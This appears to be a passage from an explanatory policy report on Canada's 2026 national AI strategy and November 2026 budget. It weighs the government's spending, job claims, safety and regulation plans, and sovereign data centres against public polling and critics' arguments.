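| Powering shared prosperity | $500 million for regional programs that help businesses adopt AI, and $200 million for health projects |
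| Building the sovereign AI foundation | A public supercomputer and large data centres under Canadian control |
| Scaling Canadian champions | A $500 million fund that can buy stakes in AI firms, and $700 million for affordable computing power |
| Building partnerships and alliances | Expansion of a technology alliance that Canada and Germany launched in February 2026 |

The government plans to create up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people by 2031. Half of these would come through existing programs for summer jobs and student placements, so many would be temporary. The government also expects businesses' use of AI to create jobs by 2031, but its strategy gives the number as "up to 250,000" in one place and "over 250,000" in another.

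The government gives no estimate of how many jobs AI will eliminate. If AI created 250,000 jobs and eliminated 300,000, Ottawa would meet its target while employment fell by 50,000. In its strategy, the government acknowledges that entry-level roles are shrinking and promises to track AI's effects on the labour market. The strategy contains no tax on companies that replace workers. Instead, the government offers retraining and says it wants technology that supports workers rather than displacing them.

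On safety, the government promises protection from deepfakes, safer chatbots, and work on watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. It also plans a certification program to help people find trustworthy products. The $50 million for the AI Safety Institute is a tenth of the money for regional adoption programs. Spending doesn't fully reflect priorities, because writing a strict law costs much less than subsidizing thousands of businesses. But regulators need staff to enforce a law. The Logic, a business news site, reported that it was not immediately clear how the government would enforce some of the safety measures.

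The government calls trust the "north star" of the strategy. It reasons that Canadians must use AI to benefit from it, and must trust AI before they will use it. The July survey gives reason to doubt that trust must come first, since frequent use rose while most people remained skeptical. The government also describes low literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints" on deeper use of AI, but it reports that 78 per cent of firms that have not adopted AI don't see how it would benefit their goods or services. A lack of useful products may be holding those firms back more than a lack of trust.

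### New laws, but no general AI act

An earlier attempt at a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, but the bill died in January 2025 when then Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. The 2026 strategy doesn't include a replacement. The government plans to deal with AI mainly through privacy and online safety laws, including limits on surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to decide how much to charge each customer.

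This approach could address many of the harms people already encounter, such as fake sexual images and the misuse of personal information. It is less suited to other risks, because privacy law would not necessarily stop an employer from replacing half its staff with AI, or a company from releasing a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. For dangers from the most advanced systems, the strategy relies on research, testing and cooperation with AI companies. That is lighter than the "heavy" regulation most people chose in May, though the poll did not define "heavy".

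In November the government set aside $176 million over five years, or about $35 million a year, for a regulator called the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada (Nichols, 2026, *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator*). The name suggests that the commission will deal with online harms and personal data more than with AI in general. It could still help answer doubts about enforcement if it has strong powers and uses them.

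### Sovereign data centres

The government calls a data centre "sovereign" if it operates under Canadian control and law, so that no foreign government can cut off access. Ottawa invited proposals between 15 January and 15 February 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026). The Government of Canada's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* required projects to have a planned capacity of more than 100 megawatts. Megawatts measure how much electricity a data centre can draw, which is a rough guide to its computing power.

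By June, the government was finalizing partnerships that could provide 850 megawatts by 2030. It cites an estimate that Canadian businesses will need 5,500 megawatts by then, so these projects would cover about 15 per cent. Ottawa expects large cloud companies, which are mostly foreign, to provide much of the rest, and says it will continue to welcome them.

The November budget added a promise to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity. BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) cites an estimate that the country now has 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity available, so this would be a large increase. The government was still working out the details but planned to use guarantees.

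Suppose a developer needs customers for 100 megawatts before a bank will lend it money to build. It could sign one big American company for all of it or twenty Canadian startups for 5 megawatts each, but the bank would worry that some of the startups would go bankrupt. If Ottawa promises to pay for any computing power the startups fail to buy, the bank can lend safely. The guarantee would cost taxpayers little if the startups survive, but it could cost them a great deal if demand for AI collapses.

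None of this addresses the objections of people who live near the sites. In the strategy, the government promises clean energy, strong environmental standards and "tangible benefits for local communities", but doesn't specify those benefits. Because 67 per cent of Canadians expect harm to energy and the environment, communities will probably want firm commitments on power and water before they accept a project.

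### The November 2026 budget

The Government of Canada presented *Budget 2026* (2026) on 5 November. LeBrun counted $2.6 billion in spending explicitly tied to AI programs. This total includes money for the June strategy, so it partly overlaps with the earlier $2.3 billion. The budget also highlights a recent $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses and governments.

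The budget relies mostly on growth to address jobs. The government offers tax deductions for data centre equipment. *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* (McIntyre, 2026) also reports a new incentive for technology entrepreneurs and investors. If these measures work, they will create jobs at AI companies. They also lower taxes for parts of the technology industry, while most people in the May poll wanted some companies to pay more for replacing workers.

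The government will also spend $1 billion on new technology for its own departments. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) says the money is for adopting AI and notes that Ottawa is on pace to shrink the public service by 10 per cent by 2029. People who already expect AI to eliminate jobs may well see a connection, although the cuts don't show that AI is replacing federal workers.

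It isn't clear how much of the $1 billion will go to AI. *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026) describes a fund for speeding up information technology projects in general and says the government has given no further details. Either way, the plan may be too fast for the 70 per cent who want caution. The government's June promise to keep people in charge of meaningful decisions could ease some of their worries if departments honour it.

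The main new safety item is the funding for the digital commission. *Chapter 5* (Government of Canada, 2026), the budget's security chapter, lists stronger privacy protections among actions already taken and safer online spaces among new measures. It places AI alongside fraud and other threats, and says the government is advancing AI's "safe and responsible use".

### The cases for speed and for caution

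The government's economic case starts with how few Canadian businesses use AI. According to the strategy, about 8 per cent of small and medium-sized firms have adopted it, compared with 18 per cent in France and 26 per cent in Germany. Ottawa wants 60 per cent of all businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent. It hopes AI will help raise the country's economic output by 3 per cent, or nearly $200 billion, but it doesn't show how it calculated this estimate.

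The strategy's best evidence is about particular uses of AI. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, an AI system monitors patients and warns staff when someone is likely to get worse. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 per cent after the hospital introduced it. That is a strong reason to try the system elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that AI would help an insurance office or a restaurant.

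The government also cites an international survey in which 80 per cent of workers in manufacturing and finance said AI had improved their performance. Workers may not judge their own performance accurately, and a survey of workers leaves out people who lost their jobs because of AI.

The case also rests on sovereignty. If Canadian hospitals and banks depend on foreign AI systems, a foreign government could restrict their access. This argument has some public support and doesn't depend on optimistic forecasts of economic growth. But it supports building Canadian systems more strongly than adopting AI quickly, because a business that rushes to adopt AI today will often choose an American product.

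Critics at the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, want Canadians to resist AI. In *Think twice*, Mertins-Kirkwood and Pettigrew (2026) argue that "the harms of the AI industry outweigh the speculative benefits of AI adoption". Their guide covers subjects including jobs, energy, education and human rights.

Mertins-Kirkwood was more measured about the budget in comments to The Watchdog, saying that the government is not necessarily wrong but lacks evidence that its investments will deliver productivity and prosperity. This criticism is more convincing, because a government that spends billions of dollars should have to show that the spending is likely to work. The claim that AI's harms outweigh its benefits is about as speculative as the government's forecast, since nobody can yet add them up for the whole country.

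Other critics object more to the strategy's lack of detail than to AI itself. Global News reported that Melissa Lantsman, deputy leader of the Conservatives, described the strategy as very ambitious but short on specifics.

Carney has said, "The question isn't whether AI will transform our lives. It will." *Trust AI, they say* (Kuijper Dickson, 2026), a skeptical editorial in a local Quebec newspaper, quoted the line. Carney may well be right, but governments can still influence how quickly AI spreads and who pays when it causes harm. Most people in the May poll preferred caution on those choices.

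### Whether officials cited the polling

The government used opinion polls in the strategy but doesn't appear to have cited the Angus Reid Institute's. The strategy doesn't name the pollsters, but it includes figures that match Leger's August 2025 result on whether AI is good or harmful for society and Research Co.'s finding that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity.

The strategy also cites the KPMG and University of Melbourne study, which ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems. The Logic reported that Carney acknowledged that Canada ranks low on training, literacy and trust.

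There is no evidence that the Institute's surveys influenced federal policy. A draft of the strategy leaked before the May results came out, and the July survey came a month after the strategy's launch. Officials could have considered both surveys when they prepared the November budget, but no minister appears to have said so. Ottawa had been trying to update its privacy and online safety laws for years, so the promised laws are not a sign of influence either.

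AI minister Evan Solomon writes in the strategy that its approach is what "Canadians told us they wanted", referring to a public consultation that drew more than 11,000 submissions. People chose whether to take part, so those with a strong interest in AI, including companies that sell it, were probably overrepresented. The polls are a better guide to what most Canadians want, though the consultation may have given the government useful ideas.
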